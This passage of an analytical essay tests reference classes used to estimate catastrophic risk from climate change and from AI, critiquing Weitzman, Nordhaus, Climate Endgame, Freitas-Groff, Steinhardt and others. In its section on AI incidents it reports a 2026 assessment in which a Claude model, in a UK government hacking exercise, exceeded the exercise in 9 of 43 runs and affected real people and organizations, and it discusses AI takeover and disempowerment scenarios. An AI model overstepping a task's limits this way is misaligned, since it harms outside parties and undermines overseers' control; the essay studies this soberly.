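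Their stronger objection is that skill in one field may not carry over to another. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to believe it. A forecaster's answers to a thousand questions about bank failures, dam collapses and coups would show whether they overestimate the probability of unlikely events of those kinds. Anyone who relies on the same person's forecasts about nuclear winter or human extinction has to assume that these questions are similar enough to the earlier ones, and so has to choose a reference class for the forecaster as well as for the disaster.

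## Testing the comparisons made for climate change

In his 2009 paper, Weitzman compared climate change with other hazards that might do similar harm: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves), pandemics, runaway computer systems and nuclear proliferation. He thought none of them was nearly as critical as climate change, though he said this might be "little more than raw intuition".

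Weitzman argued that very little limits how bad climate change could get. People can dismiss an extreme outcome more easily if they have data on many similar cases, or if they know a general principle that makes it implausible. He thought people had neither for climate change, and he contrasted it with two hazards for which they had one or the other.

There is a fairly good argument against the fear that engineered genes from genetically modified crops will escape into the wild and wreck ecosystems. Wild plants have been through countless mutations over millions of years, and the survivors are well adapted, so a gene that people chose for its usefulness on farms is unlikely to help a wild plant compete. The argument is much weaker for a virus that someone designs to kill people, which also falls under "biotechnology".

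The risk of an asteroid impact can be estimated from data. Weitzman put the chance of a climate cataclysm at 1% over two centuries and called this roughly 10,000 times the chance of an impact of a size that occurs once in 100 million years. The chance of such an impact in 200 years is 200 ÷ 100,000,000, or 0.0002%, so the correct ratio is 5,000.

The choice of asteroid matters more than this slip. An impact that happens once in 100 million years is at least as rare as the one that ended the dinosaurs. An asteroid 1.5 kilometers wide might kill a quarter of humanity, and one that size hits about every 1.4 million years. Using that asteroid reduces the ratio to 70. A fair comparison would then also count warming that might kill a quarter of humanity. If 10°C is enough to do that, and its chance is 5%, as Weitzman thought, the ratio is 350.

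Weitzman examined only these two other risks, which are probably the best understood. Engineered pandemics and runaway computer systems have neither a long record nor an obvious limiting principle, so by his test they might rank as high as climate change or higher.

### How Weitzman reached 5% and 1%

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows if carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays doubled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, cited 22 studies of it in 2007. For each study, Weitzman took the level of warming that had a 5% chance of being exceeded, and these levels averaged 7°C. After looking over the same studies, he judged the chance of exceeding 10°C to be about 1%.

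He then added feedbacks that most models left out, such as methane escaping from thawing permafrost. The standard formula is:

sensitivity = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − *g*)

Warming without feedbacks is 1.2°C, and *g* is the share of the final warming that feedbacks supply. A sensitivity of 7°C means *g* is about 0.83. One study suggested that heat-driven releases of greenhouse gases add 0.067 to *g*, which raises it to about 0.9 and the warming to 11.5°C. The same addition raises 3°C to only 3.6°C but 10°C to 22.6°C, because a small increase in *g* adds much more warming when *g* is already close to 1.

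Weitzman rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

Nordhaus objected to averaging the studies' upper limits, because a large sample should count for far more than a small one. Suppose one researcher estimates an average from ten observations and another estimates it from 10,000. If the true average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the upper 5% limits are about 0.52 and 0.016. Averaging these limits gives 0.27, but pooling the observations gives 0.016. Nordhaus also saw no evidence for nearly doubling the upper limits to allow for extra feedbacks, and he noted that Weitzman hadn't considered how long those feedbacks would take.

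Weitzman replied that the 22 studies were more like rival models than samples from one population. He wrote that he would still find the risk disturbing even if Nordhaus's point lowered the estimated chance of warming above 10°C from 5% to 2%. Both were partly right, because independent evidence about one quantity should narrow the range, but an error common to all the studies would not cancel out.

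### What has happened to those inputs

The IPCC's 2021 report combined several kinds of evidence and narrowed the range of estimates for climate sensitivity. According to *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the report's best estimate is 3°C, with a "likely" range of 2.5°C to 4°C. The report's "very likely" range, which should hold with 90% probability, is 2°C to 5°C.

Weitzman's method can be rerun with these figures. If there is a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 5°C, his feedback step raises that threshold to about 7°C, compared with 11.5°C in 2009. Estimating the chance of still higher warming requires a probability curve, and at least two fit the IPCC's figures well. One assumes that *g* is normally distributed, and the other that sensitivity is log-normally distributed.

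| Eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, with extra feedbacks | Weitzman's figure | Normal curve for *g* | Log-normal sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10°C | 5% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| More than 20°C | 1% | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Both of Weitzman's inputs now look too high. The chance of more than 10°C falls by a factor of four to seven. The chance of more than 20°C falls by a factor of four on one curve and about ninety on the other, although the two curves agree closely over the IPCC's range. Weitzman was right that the chance of extreme warming depends on assumptions nobody can check, but under reasonable assumptions it is now much lower.

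Kemp and colleagues also say the IPCC gives an 18% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C, but the published ranges imply about 9% on either curve.

Later estimates of climate sensitivity still disagree. In 2023 a team led by James Hansen, a former NASA climate scientist, put it at 4.8°C. In 2024 a team led by Vincent Cooper of the University of Washington used evidence from the last ice age to estimate it at 2.9°C, with a 90% range of 2.1°C to 4.1°C. If Hansen's team is right, Weitzman's feedback step would make warming of more than 6°C the typical result of doubling carbon dioxide.

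### Past climates as a limit on warming

Nordhaus proposed a 12°C ceiling on climate sensitivity to supply the limit that Weitzman said was missing. He based it on ice cores from Vostok, Antarctica, which show temperature and carbon dioxide rising and falling together. Carbon dioxide causes warming, but warming also releases carbon dioxide from the oceans, so a simple regression that attributes the whole relationship to carbon dioxide exaggerates the gas's effect on temperature. Since the true sensitivity must then be lower than the regression's estimate, Nordhaus could use that estimate as an upper limit. It was about 13°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, or 10.8°C after he allowed for the poles warming more than the rest of the planet.

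The comparison with past climates recorded in ice cores passes the causal test fairly well because the physics is the same, but it covers mostly colder periods. Weitzman pointed out that over 800,000 years carbon dioxide stayed between about 180 and 280 parts per million and never rose by more than 25 parts per million in a thousand years. It is now above 420 and rises by 25 in about a decade. The ice record contains no example of a warm planet heating this quickly.

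Some feedbacks might appear only in a warmer world. Kemp and colleagues cite a simulation in which the breakup of low clouds over the oceans adds about 8°C of warming, at carbon dioxide concentrations the world could approach by the end of this century. An ice-age record could not show such an effect, so a limit derived from it could be too low.

In the IPCC's worst scenarios, temperatures by the 22nd century match those of the early Eocene, about 50 million years ago. Mammals and forests did well then, which is evidence that such temperatures don't make the planet uninhabitable. But they had far longer to adjust than we would, and they didn't depend on a few grain crops. Past climates are therefore much less useful for estimating how many people a hotter planet could feed than for judging how hot it might get.

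### Collapsed economies as a comparison for damage

The national collapses in output that Nordhaus used to measure economic harm were fairly common. His data covered 6,543 overlapping ten-year periods. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of them, and the average fall in those cases was 30%. It fell by more than half in 1.1% of all the periods. A separate study of 24 relatively rich countries over about a century found that a country had a 1.7% chance per year of entering a disaster, in which consumption fell by 30% on average.

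Climate had little to do with the twenty largest collapses in output per person. Nordhaus roughly attributed ten of them to wars, seven to the oil market, and the rest to a revolution and what he called "economic plagues". In Liberia, output per person fell 89% between 1984 and 1994. He thought climate damage was unlikely to cause as much economic stress as the Second World War, genocide or long civil wars.

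He also looked at 25 of the deadliest natural disasters since 1950 and found that none caused a major economic collapse. In his data, droughts in India killed 1.5 million people between 1965 and 1967, yet output per person grew by roughly 20% over the following decade. This is reassuring about the economy, but it also shows that output is a poor measure of catastrophe when the threshold is a number of deaths. Very poor people produce little that national accounts record, so a famine can kill many of them without much effect on total output.

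The collapses resemble climate damage in some ways, since both test whether a society can cope with scarcity and avoid violence. But each collapse, including Liberia's, left the world economy intact, and most ended within years. Warming can last for centuries and affect every country at once. Nordhaus's tail exponents, which range from about 2.3 to 4.5 depending on the sample, therefore describe only national disasters.

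The data on past wars are more useful for estimating what might happen to the economy if warming starts a war. They don't show how often warming starts wars.

Direct estimates of climate damage vary widely. Breakthrough Institute's *Fact Checking "The Language of Climate Politics"* quotes an estimate from Nordhaus's model that 3°C of warming would reduce output by 1.62%. In 2024 the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated that each degree reduces world output by about 12%. Breakthrough Institute's *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus* attacks their method, but also quotes the climate economist Gernot Wagner, who thought the results would make a massive difference if they held up. According to Salata Institute's *Environmental economists respond to Trump administration climate report*, the US Department of Energy published a report in July 2025 that described warming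 as less economically damaging than commonly believed, and a group of environmental economists published a response. Even if the 12% estimate is right, we could not work out from it alone how many people would die.

### The dispute over *Climate Endgame*

Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes. They defined a global catastrophe as the loss of 25% of humanity and "global decimation" as the loss of 10%, in each case with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. They meant 10% to mark a loss with a precedent and 25% one without, and they called the figures partly arbitrary. (On Steinhardt's figures, the Black Death killed 27%, so even the higher threshold may have a precedent.)

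They gave four reasons for concern:

- Climate change played a part in the fall of some past societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions.
- It could start or worsen other disasters, such as wars and epidemics.
- Many smaller harms could combine, as failures did in the financial crisis of 2007–2008.
- It could prevent people from recovering after some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

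The first reason, that climate change contributed to past societal collapses, is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because it leaves out societies that survived similar changes. Kemp and colleagues themselves urge care in drawing lessons from societies that lacked modern trade and transport.

About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. In a scenario with fairly high emissions and population growth, about 2 billion would live in such places by 2070. The yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production in the four leading maize regions is projected to rise from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. These figures measure exposure to heat and the risk of crop losses. Estimating deaths from them requires assumptions about trade, income and adaptation.

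Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that catastrophe deserves study but denied that researchers had neglected it. About half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC impact reports referred to the highest-emissions scenarios, which many researchers now consider implausible. Burgess and colleagues also rejected the scenario behind the 2 billion figure, because it assumes that the world in 2100 relies heavily on coal and has no climate policy. A more plausible high scenario gives 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming by 2100 and damage of about 2% to 15% of world output. Incomes more than double in most countries even under pessimistic growth assumptions, and a 15% loss from a doubled income would still leave people 70% richer than today.

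They warned that exaggeration can do harm too. Fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, for example, contributed to forced sterilization and to China's one-child policy.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, accepted that the highest emissions looked unlikely. But the climate could respond more strongly than expected, and emissions could continue after 2100. They also pointed out that high warming and catastrophe are different things, because moderate warming could be catastrophic for a fragile society. They listed five factors: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. If each has a 99% chance of turning out without catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is:

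1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

The distinction between warming and catastrophe is useful, but the calculation adds very little. The 99% is invented, and changing it to 99.9% lowers the result to 0.5%. The formula also assumes that a bad result in any one factor is enough. If all five had to go wrong, each with an independent 1% chance, the result would be one in ten billion. Neither assumption is realistic. High emissions kill few people unless the climate responds and societies fail to cope, but a very bad result in one factor can lead to catastrophe even when another is mild.

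Burgess and colleagues are more convincing about emissions, but Kemp and colleagues make the better case about the limits of average economic damage as a measure of risk, because a world that is richer on average can still have a famine.

### A scale that newspapers read as a forecast

In January 2025 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, published a report with the University of Exeter. Trust, Saye and colleagues (2025), in *Planetary Solvency*, proposed managing global risks as insurers manage the risk of going bankrupt. An appendix sets out a five-level scale:

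| Level | Warming | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Below 1.5°C by 2050, with limited overshoot | Over 80 million |
| Severe | Limited to 1.5°C by 2050, after overshoot | Over 400 million |
| Decimation | Limited to 2°C by 2050 | Over 800 million |
| Catastrophic | 2°C or more by 2050 | Over 2 billion |
| Extreme | 3°C or more by 2050 | Over 4 billion |

They also rated "catastrophic" warming before 2050 as highly likely, which on their scale means a chance of at least 90%. A reader who combines the rating with the table would expect 2 billion deaths. Grist's *Global economy could face 50% loss in GDP between 2070 and 2090* reported that 3°C or more by 2050 could cause over 4 billion deaths.

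The table doesn't support that reading. Trust and colleagues describe the scale as a way to rank impacts, "not a prediction or central scenario", and they did not assess mortality because so little research exists. Each column has its own thresholds, so a hazard can be at different levels in different columns. They rated the climate in 2024 as "severe", the level listed beside 400 million deaths, but rated deaths as "limited". climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026) also concludes that the death figures were used to test a method.

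In a mailing-list post, *4BD Launch Event*, Spratt (2026) reports that someone associated with the actuaries traced the figures to the table of definitions in *Climate Endgame*. This is second-hand, but both tables use the word "decimation" and thresholds of 10% and 25%. Only the actuaries' table has a 50% threshold. If the account is right, a forecast of how many people would die began as a definition of how many deaths would count as a catastrophe.

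The report's economic evidence has also weakened. Trust and colleagues cited a forecast that climate change would reduce world output by 19% by 2050, which matches the figure in a 2024 *Nature* study retracted in December 2025. Trust and colleagues' concern about the speed of warming is better founded. Actuarial Post's *Actuaries and scientists call for a Planetary Solvency plan* describes a later report by the same organizations, which says that air pollution currently hides about 0.5°C of warming and that this effect is disappearing as the air gets cleaner.

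### Serious or existential

In October 2025 the Microsoft co-founder and philanthropist Bill Gates published *Three tough truths about climate*, a memo for that year's United Nations climate conference (Gates, 2025). He rejected the view that climate change will soon "decimate civilization" and wrote that it "will not lead to humanity's demise". He expected 2°C to 3°C of warming by 2100, and noted that the International Energy Agency's forecast of carbon dioxide emissions in 2040 had fallen from 50 billion tons to 30 billion in ten years. He argued that poverty and disease would remain bigger threats to most poor people than climate change.

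Worland (2025) wrote in *Time* that Bill Gates's memo "ignited a firestorm". Hulme (2025), in *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, agreed with Gates that climate change is a real but not existential risk. Deccan Herald's *Bill Gates says climate change will not lead to humanity's demise* (2025) pointed out that the memo did not address tipping points.

Gates compared climate change with malaria and malnutrition, which is sensible for deciding how to spend an aid budget. But comparing expected harm to the poor is little help in judging the chance of a rare global disaster. He also cited a University of Chicago finding that economic growth in poor countries more than halves projected climate deaths. That finding assumes the growth will happen, and an extreme outcome would prevent it.

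In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000, the same as his figure for nuclear war and a thousand times his figure for asteroids and comets. He didn't calculate it from a historical record, and he warned that his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. He had trouble finding a way for heat alone to end humanity, since even 20°C of warming would leave many coastal and highland areas cool enough to survive in, so most of his estimate reflects dangers he might have missed.

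Gates and Ord disagree less than their language suggests. A person can think climate change will not end humanity and still give it a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. Whether that chance is small depends on what someone is deciding.

### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system shifts into a different state, often irreversibly. In early 2025 Trust and colleagues considered the loss of coral reefs likely at current temperatures and thought the world might already have triggered the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. That October, an international group of about 160 scientists concluded that warm-water reefs had passed their tipping point.

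The evidence is more mixed for the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northward. In February 2025 a British team tested 34 climate models under extreme conditions, and the circulation weakened in all of them but did not collapse. In August another team looked at simulations that continue beyond 2100. The northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of those with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. The two teams used different time spans and definitions of a shutdown, so both results could be right.

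A shutdown could badly damage farming. Trust and colleagues cite a study in which a shutdown combined with 2.5°C of warming roughly halves the land suitable for wheat and maize. That could cause famine, although farmers might have decades to change crops or move.

According to Kemp and colleagues, about 2°C of warming could commit the West Antarctic ice sheet to irreversible loss, and 6°C to 9°C could commit East Antarctica to losses that raise the sea by more than 40 meters. Most of this would take many centuries, so although the loss would be huge and permanent, it could hardly kill a tenth of humanity within five years. Tipping points therefore support calling climate change irreversible much more than they support calling it sudden.

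### Climate as a killer and as a contributor

The Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg points out that deaths from climate-related disasters, such as heatwaves, storms and floods, have fallen sharply. The London School of Economics (LSE) replies that climate change is making many kinds of extreme weather worse. Both can be true, because warnings, stronger buildings and higher incomes save lives even as the weather gets more dangerous.

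The University of Chicago researchers whose work Gates cites estimated in 2020 that, with high emissions, heat would cause about 73 extra deaths per 100,000 people in 2100. In a world of 10 billion people, that is 7.3 million deaths a year, roughly as many as all infectious diseases cause now. At that rate, the total would pass 10 million in less than two years. But killing 10% of humanity in five years would take 200 million deaths a year, about 27 times as many.

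Famine could kill faster. The best historical comparison may be the famine of 1876–1879 in Steinhardt's list, which killed 1.2% of humanity. A strong El Niño (a natural warming of the Pacific) brought drought to India, China and Brazil at once. Although the drought was natural, the famine is relevant because several regions lost their harvests together and governments failed to feed people. A famine that killed 10% of humanity would have to be about eight times as deadly relative to population, in a world that grows and moves food far better. However, a permanent change in climate would outlast the nineteenth-century drought.

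War is the hardest route to assess. In 2019 a group of experts led by Katharine Mach of Stanford University estimated that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They thought other causes, such as poverty and weak government, mattered more. Evidence from civil wars is also a poor guide to how nuclear powers would behave.

Even a small effect of warming on the risk of nuclear war could matter, though. The median forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe in the 2022 tournament were 4% and 8%. If these chances would be a tenth lower in a stable climate, warming accounts for 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. The tenth is an assumption, but on these figures climate change might raise the chance of a catastrophe of that size more through war than through heat. An analyst who counts deaths from warming-induced nuclear war under climate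 change should not count them again under nuclear war when totaling the risks.

### Verdicts by threshold and mechanism

These judgments are for the period to 2100, except where the harm is permanent.

| Threshold | Heat, storms and floods | Contribution to famine and war |
|---|---|---|
| UK level 5, for example 1,000 deaths | Already met: heat killed nearly 3,000 people in England in the summer of 2022 | Likely somewhere in the world, less likely in the UK |
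| 10 million deaths or $10 trillion, with no time limit | Likely | Likely |
| 10% of humanity dead within five years | Very unlikely | Possible, mainly through nuclear war or several failed harvests |
| 25% of humanity dead | Extremely unlikely | Unlikely without a very large nuclear war |
| Irreversible collapse of civilization | Unlikely, though lasting warming could hinder recovery | Possible, especially after another catastrophe |
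| Human extinction | Extremely unlikely | Very unlikely, with no reliable estimate |

Reasonably good evidence supports the verdicts on direct harm for warming of up to about 4°C. Those verdicts would change if climate sensitivity proved near the top of the range, or if a feedback such as the loss of low clouds turned out to be real. The verdicts on famine and war depend much more on politics, and better climate models would make them only slightly more certain.

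## Testing the comparisons made for AI

Estimates of climate risk can draw on physics and on records of past climates. Nobody has yet built an AI as powerful as the ones people fear might end humanity, so a reference class for such an AI has to consist of other things. Freitas-Groff, who knew of no earlier attempt to collect such classes, looked at species, inventions, organizations, products, early AI systems and other extinction threats.

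He puts the chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He also estimates that superhuman AI would come to control 5% to 60% of the resources available to people. This control need not be harmful, because an AI could run much of the economy on people's behalf. He therefore expects existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, to fall between the two ranges.

| Reference class | Extinction within fifty years: average (lowest to highest) | Share of resources controlled: average (lowest to highest) |
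|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.7% (0 to 67%) | 6% (near 0 to 50%) |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% (0 to 0.06%) | No estimate |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% (0.6% to 6.3%) | 13.7% (1.3% to 17.8%) |
| States and companies | No estimate | 20% (4.7% to 50%) |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% (0 to 0.5%) | 30.5% (34% to 69%) |
| Defective products | 2.3% (near 0 to 58.5%) | No estimate |

(Two figures for AI systems need a comment. Freitas-Groff gives 0.1% as the highest chance of extinction, but that is his ten-year figure, and his yearly rate implies 0.5% over fifty years. His average share of resources is below his lowest estimate, so it probably includes an allowance for slow change that the range leaves out.)

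The averages in the table are weighted arithmetic means. His average for extinction across all the classes is 3.75%. He gives the species class the most weight. If it had half the weight, it would account for 3.3 of those 3.75 percentage points, so the overall result depends mainly on whether AI resembles a new species.

### Newly capable species

People who worry about AI often point out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Freitas-Groff takes this comparison seriously because most arguments about dangerous AI are about intelligence in general. If intelligent agents tend to gather resources without regard for others, animals should tend to do so too.

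About half of the world's species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape and about 450 species of primate, and Freitas-Groff knew of no other primate that had caused extinctions. He therefore also divided the human figure by 8 and by 450:

- If AI is like humans, the rate is 50%.
- If AI is like an average great ape, it is 6.25%.
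- If AI is like an average primate, it is 0.11%.

All three figures come from a single observation, and the choice of divisor changes the result 450-fold. The arithmetic mean of the three is 19% and the geometric mean is 3.3%. For the full class, which includes other animals and invasive species, the means are 6.7% and 0.5%. The geometric mean is hard to justify here because the figures measure different things, depending on what AI is compared with.

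The arithmetic mean is easier to interpret. If AI will either be to people what humans were to mammoths or cause no extinctions, an average of 6.7% means a 13% chance that the comparison with humans is right. The fossil record gives no reason to prefer 13% to 1% or 60%.

Speed also matters, because humans took thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna. Under one of Freitas-Groff's assumptions, AI moves no faster than a biological species and causes almost no extinctions in fifty years. Under another, its pace depends on how many computations it performs, and fifty years is enough time for it to do everything humans did. The 6.7% is a compromise between these assumptions.

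How humans caused extinctions is more informative than the average extinction rate. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of megafauna died out, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where many animals had evolved alongside humans. Freitas-Groff sees a possible parallel with AI that improves suddenly. If people instead live with steadily improving AI for decades, Africa may be the better comparison, provided they use that time to develop defenses.

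Megafauna also differ from people in ways that probably contributed to their extinction. They bred slowly, whereas people number more than eight billion, live on every continent and eat almost anything. The other human species are closer to us, but the share that we drove to extinction depends on which species are counted. Perhaps one of about 18 species in the genus *Homo*, the Neanderthals, died out because of *Homo sapiens*, a rate of about 6%. Most of the 18, however, disappeared before modern humans could have harmed them. Every other human species still alive when modern humans spread across the world has since died out, which looks like a rate of 100%. Climate may explain some of those losses, though, and Neanderthals interbred with our ancestors.

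### Known extinction threats

An educated reader who hears that AI might kill everyone could reasonably group the claim with those about other alleged threats to humanity. Freitas-Groff's two reasons are that the case for danger from AI, like the case for many other threats, consists mostly of arguments, and that killing every human is difficult whatever the cause.

The entries in this class use different thresholds. The asteroid figure is the chance of an impact that threatens mass extinction, and the supernova figure is the chance of losing more than 30% of the ozone layer. Some people might survive either event. Other entries count a permanent collapse of civilization as well as extinction.

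The largest figure, about 1 in 90,000 a year for bioterrorism, comes from a power law extended to eight billion deaths. If all entries are weighted equally, it accounts for about 60% of the average. Freitas-Groff also removed the original researchers' downward adjustment.

The choice of sources has the opposite effect. He kept only estimates with some empirical basis, including one of 1 in 2 million a year for nuclear war. Ord's estimate, which rests on judgment, is 1 in 1,000 per century, twenty times as high. Leaving out such estimates makes the class easier to defend, but it may also select the threats that people understand best and have found least dangerous.

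The class does worst on the causal test because an AI with a goal that required human extinction might look for survivors, which asteroids do not do. For this reason, Freitas-Groff expects the class to understate the risk. The difference matters only if someone builds an AI with such a goal and enough power to pursue it, and the record of asteroids can't show how likely that is.

### Earlier inventions

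No invention has killed everyone, so Freitas-Groff used the formula for events that have never happened, with the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. His highest result, 6.3%, implies about 7 earlier inventions that seemed threatening, and his lowest, 0.6%, implies 81. He reached the larger count of inventions by picking out, from a list of historic inventions, those for which he could construct a story of extinction. For the smaller count, he took the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly describe as extinction threats and applied it to the past.

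Both counts depend on imagining what a sensible person would once have feared. Someone who knows that electricity turned out to be safe may struggle to see it as a threat, and so leave it out of the count. Adding harmless inventions that nobody feared would make the risk look too small.

The choice of prior matters even more than the count. With the Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior instead, the estimate is 0.13% for 7 inventions and 0.012% for 81. Depending on the prior and the count, the fact that people have survived all their inventions so far can therefore lead to estimates that differ about 500-fold.

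Freitas-Groff also calculated the highest rate at which the record so far would still have at least a 1% chance of occurring. This limit is 49% if the record covers 7 inventions and 5.5% if it covers 81. A short history of surviving dangerous inventions therefore can't rule out a large risk from the next one, but that is no reason to think the risk is large.

He thinks AI obviously belongs in the class, and that seems right, because AI is an invention. But "invention" is a very broad category, and most inventions could not kill everyone. The class is most useful for checking extreme claims. Anyone who says that threatening technologies usually end in extinction has to explain why none has done so. A few dozen cases are also far too few to show that the chance is one in a billion.

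### States and companies

A state or large company can do things that no individual can, so some people describe them as the only superhuman intelligences that already exist. Freitas-Groff used them to estimate what share of resources AI might control. Governments spent 44% of US national income and employed 18% of workers in rich countries, while companies held more than half of the world's assets. He halved the figures in case AI took longer than fifty years to gain similar influence.

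Organizations are a good comparison for how power can build up without anyone planning it. However, they consist of people, who can resign, vote or sell their shares, and a company's assets ultimately belong to its owners. Organizations show that people hand over a lot of control when they expect to benefit, but not what happens when the thing in control has no human members.

Freitas-Groff counts the share of people who are citizens of some state, about 99.9%, as a measure of state control, though citizenship doesn't mean that a government controls nearly all of someone's resources. He combines his measures by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Because 99.9% is odds of 999 to 1, this one entry raises that mean to 29%, above the arithmetic mean.

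### AI incidents and defective products

Freitas-Groff found existing AI systems uninformative about extinction, though they seem the most natural class for comparison. He used a public database of AI incidents going back to 1982, in which AI had killed people in at most a few dozen cases. He then fitted several curves to extrapolate from these incidents to eight billion deaths. The thin-tailed curves gave a zero chance of extinction. The fattest-tailed curve, fitted to data that also counted people whom governments had repressed with AI, gave a chance of about 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit.

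AI systems have also changed too much for the class to pass the stability test. Most of the recorded incidents involve simple software, so they are weak evidence about programs that plan and act on their own. People collect these incidents from news reports without counting the uneventful uses, so nobody can calculate how often a use leads to an incident.

In one 2026 case, the total number of runs is known, so a rate can be calculated. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, covers a hacking exercise that the UK government's AI Security Institute set for Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% range of about 10% to 36%), the model went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organizations. The rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the institute had left internet access on and the test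 ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Because the rate measures only how often the model overstepped, it also provides very little evidence of how much harm a more capable system could do.

Product defects give even less guidance. In Freitas-Groff's data, 58.5% of car models had a recall within fifty years, and 8.2% had one for a defect that could kill. Companies withdrew 1.4% of new drugs for safety reasons. He calculated his lowest figure, a chance of about 1 in 5 billion of dying from recalled meat, by assuming that such meat kills one in a million people who eat it. The highest figure is almost three billion times the lowest because they measure different harms.

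Recalls are also unreliable evidence of danger because they become more common when regulators get stricter, so a safer industry can have a higher recall rate. And a recall works only if the manufacturer still controls the product or can persuade its owners to return it.

### Matching the causes of past disasters

An analyst can look for causes that past disasters had in common, rather than for a class to which AI belongs. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Steinhardt's account of his list of disasters, does this for both human deaths and animal extinctions. Apart from large natural events, he found two main kinds of cause. The first was self-replicating organisms to which the victims had not adapted, such as new germs and invasive species. The second was groups of people who coordinated to seek land, resources or power.

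AI could have both sets of traits. A program can copy itself and learn from new data, and humans have had no time to evolve defenses against it. Steinhardt also thinks developers could train AI systems to coordinate in groups far larger than the roughly 150 people that evolution prepared us for. AI could also contribute less directly, by putting people out of work and causing political unrest, or by helping someone design a pathogen.

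He acknowledges that no other new technology has caused a disaster on the scale he considers, and that AI might help people prevent famines or limit climate change. But he thinks many technologies share those advantages, and almost none of them can copy themselves, adapt and coordinate as AI can. He expects AI to raise the chance of a disaster killing a tenth of humanity within 25 years from 5% to 15%.

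Matching causes is better than comparing AI with "inventions", because the analyst has to say how the harm would happen. But it doesn't count the cases where the same causes were present and no catastrophe followed. Most germs and predators never cause an extinction. Steinhardt explains that a predator that eats too much of its prey usually starves, and a germ that kills its hosts too fast stops spreading. Computer worms have copied themselves across the world since the 1980s without killing large numbers of people. If AI shares traits with past causes of mass death, that is a reason to raise an estimate of its risk, but the analyst can't tell from the traits whether to raise it by 10 percentage points or by a tenth of one.

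His explanation of why extinctions are rare also gives a reason to watch how much AI systems depend on people. Predators are most dangerous when they don't depend on any one prey species. Today's AI systems depend on people to make chips, run power plants and repair data centers, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. This protection would disappear if machines could do all of that work.

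### The argument that no class fits

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no comparison with another disaster can justify a probability estimate for AI existential risk, because none is relevant to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good theory can sometimes replace past cases, but among extinction risks they make this exception only for asteroids. Researchers can use data from nuclear tests, for example, to help calculate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far shakier than the physics of asteroids, and even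 a correct date would not show whether people could control the resulting AI.

The criticism is strongest against precise figures. For both the species and invention classes, changing one choice changed the estimate by a factor of several hundred, so reporting an average of 3.75% suggests knowledge that nobody has. The criticism is weaker against using the comparisons to set rough limits or to identify which assumption two people disagree about.

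Defenders of forecasting reply that words such as "negligible" are also forecasts, but vaguer, so refusing to give numbers doesn't avoid the problem. They also point to forecasts of political events that had no obvious set of past cases to compare them with. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. That is a single success, and wars between neighbors have many more precedents than AI takeovers.

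A better argument for using numbers is that they can reveal inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance of a cyberattack in which AI shuts down a country's power grid at 1%. The skeptic also says such an attack would raise their estimate of extinction risk to 1 in 1,000. These beliefs can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk implies an overall risk of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's figure. This check needs no reference class, but it doesn't show which of the three numbers should change.

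Uncertainty also makes it harder to be confident that AI is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected in the comments that someone who thinks the risk can't be estimated has no basis for saying that restrictions would increase it. The objection is a good one. Narayanan and Kapoor promise to argue for the claim later, but that argument would also have to rely on theory, judgment or past cases. They also say that people who want to restrict freedom should bear the burden of proof, but that is a principle about how governments should act when they don't know the risk, not evidence that the risk is low.

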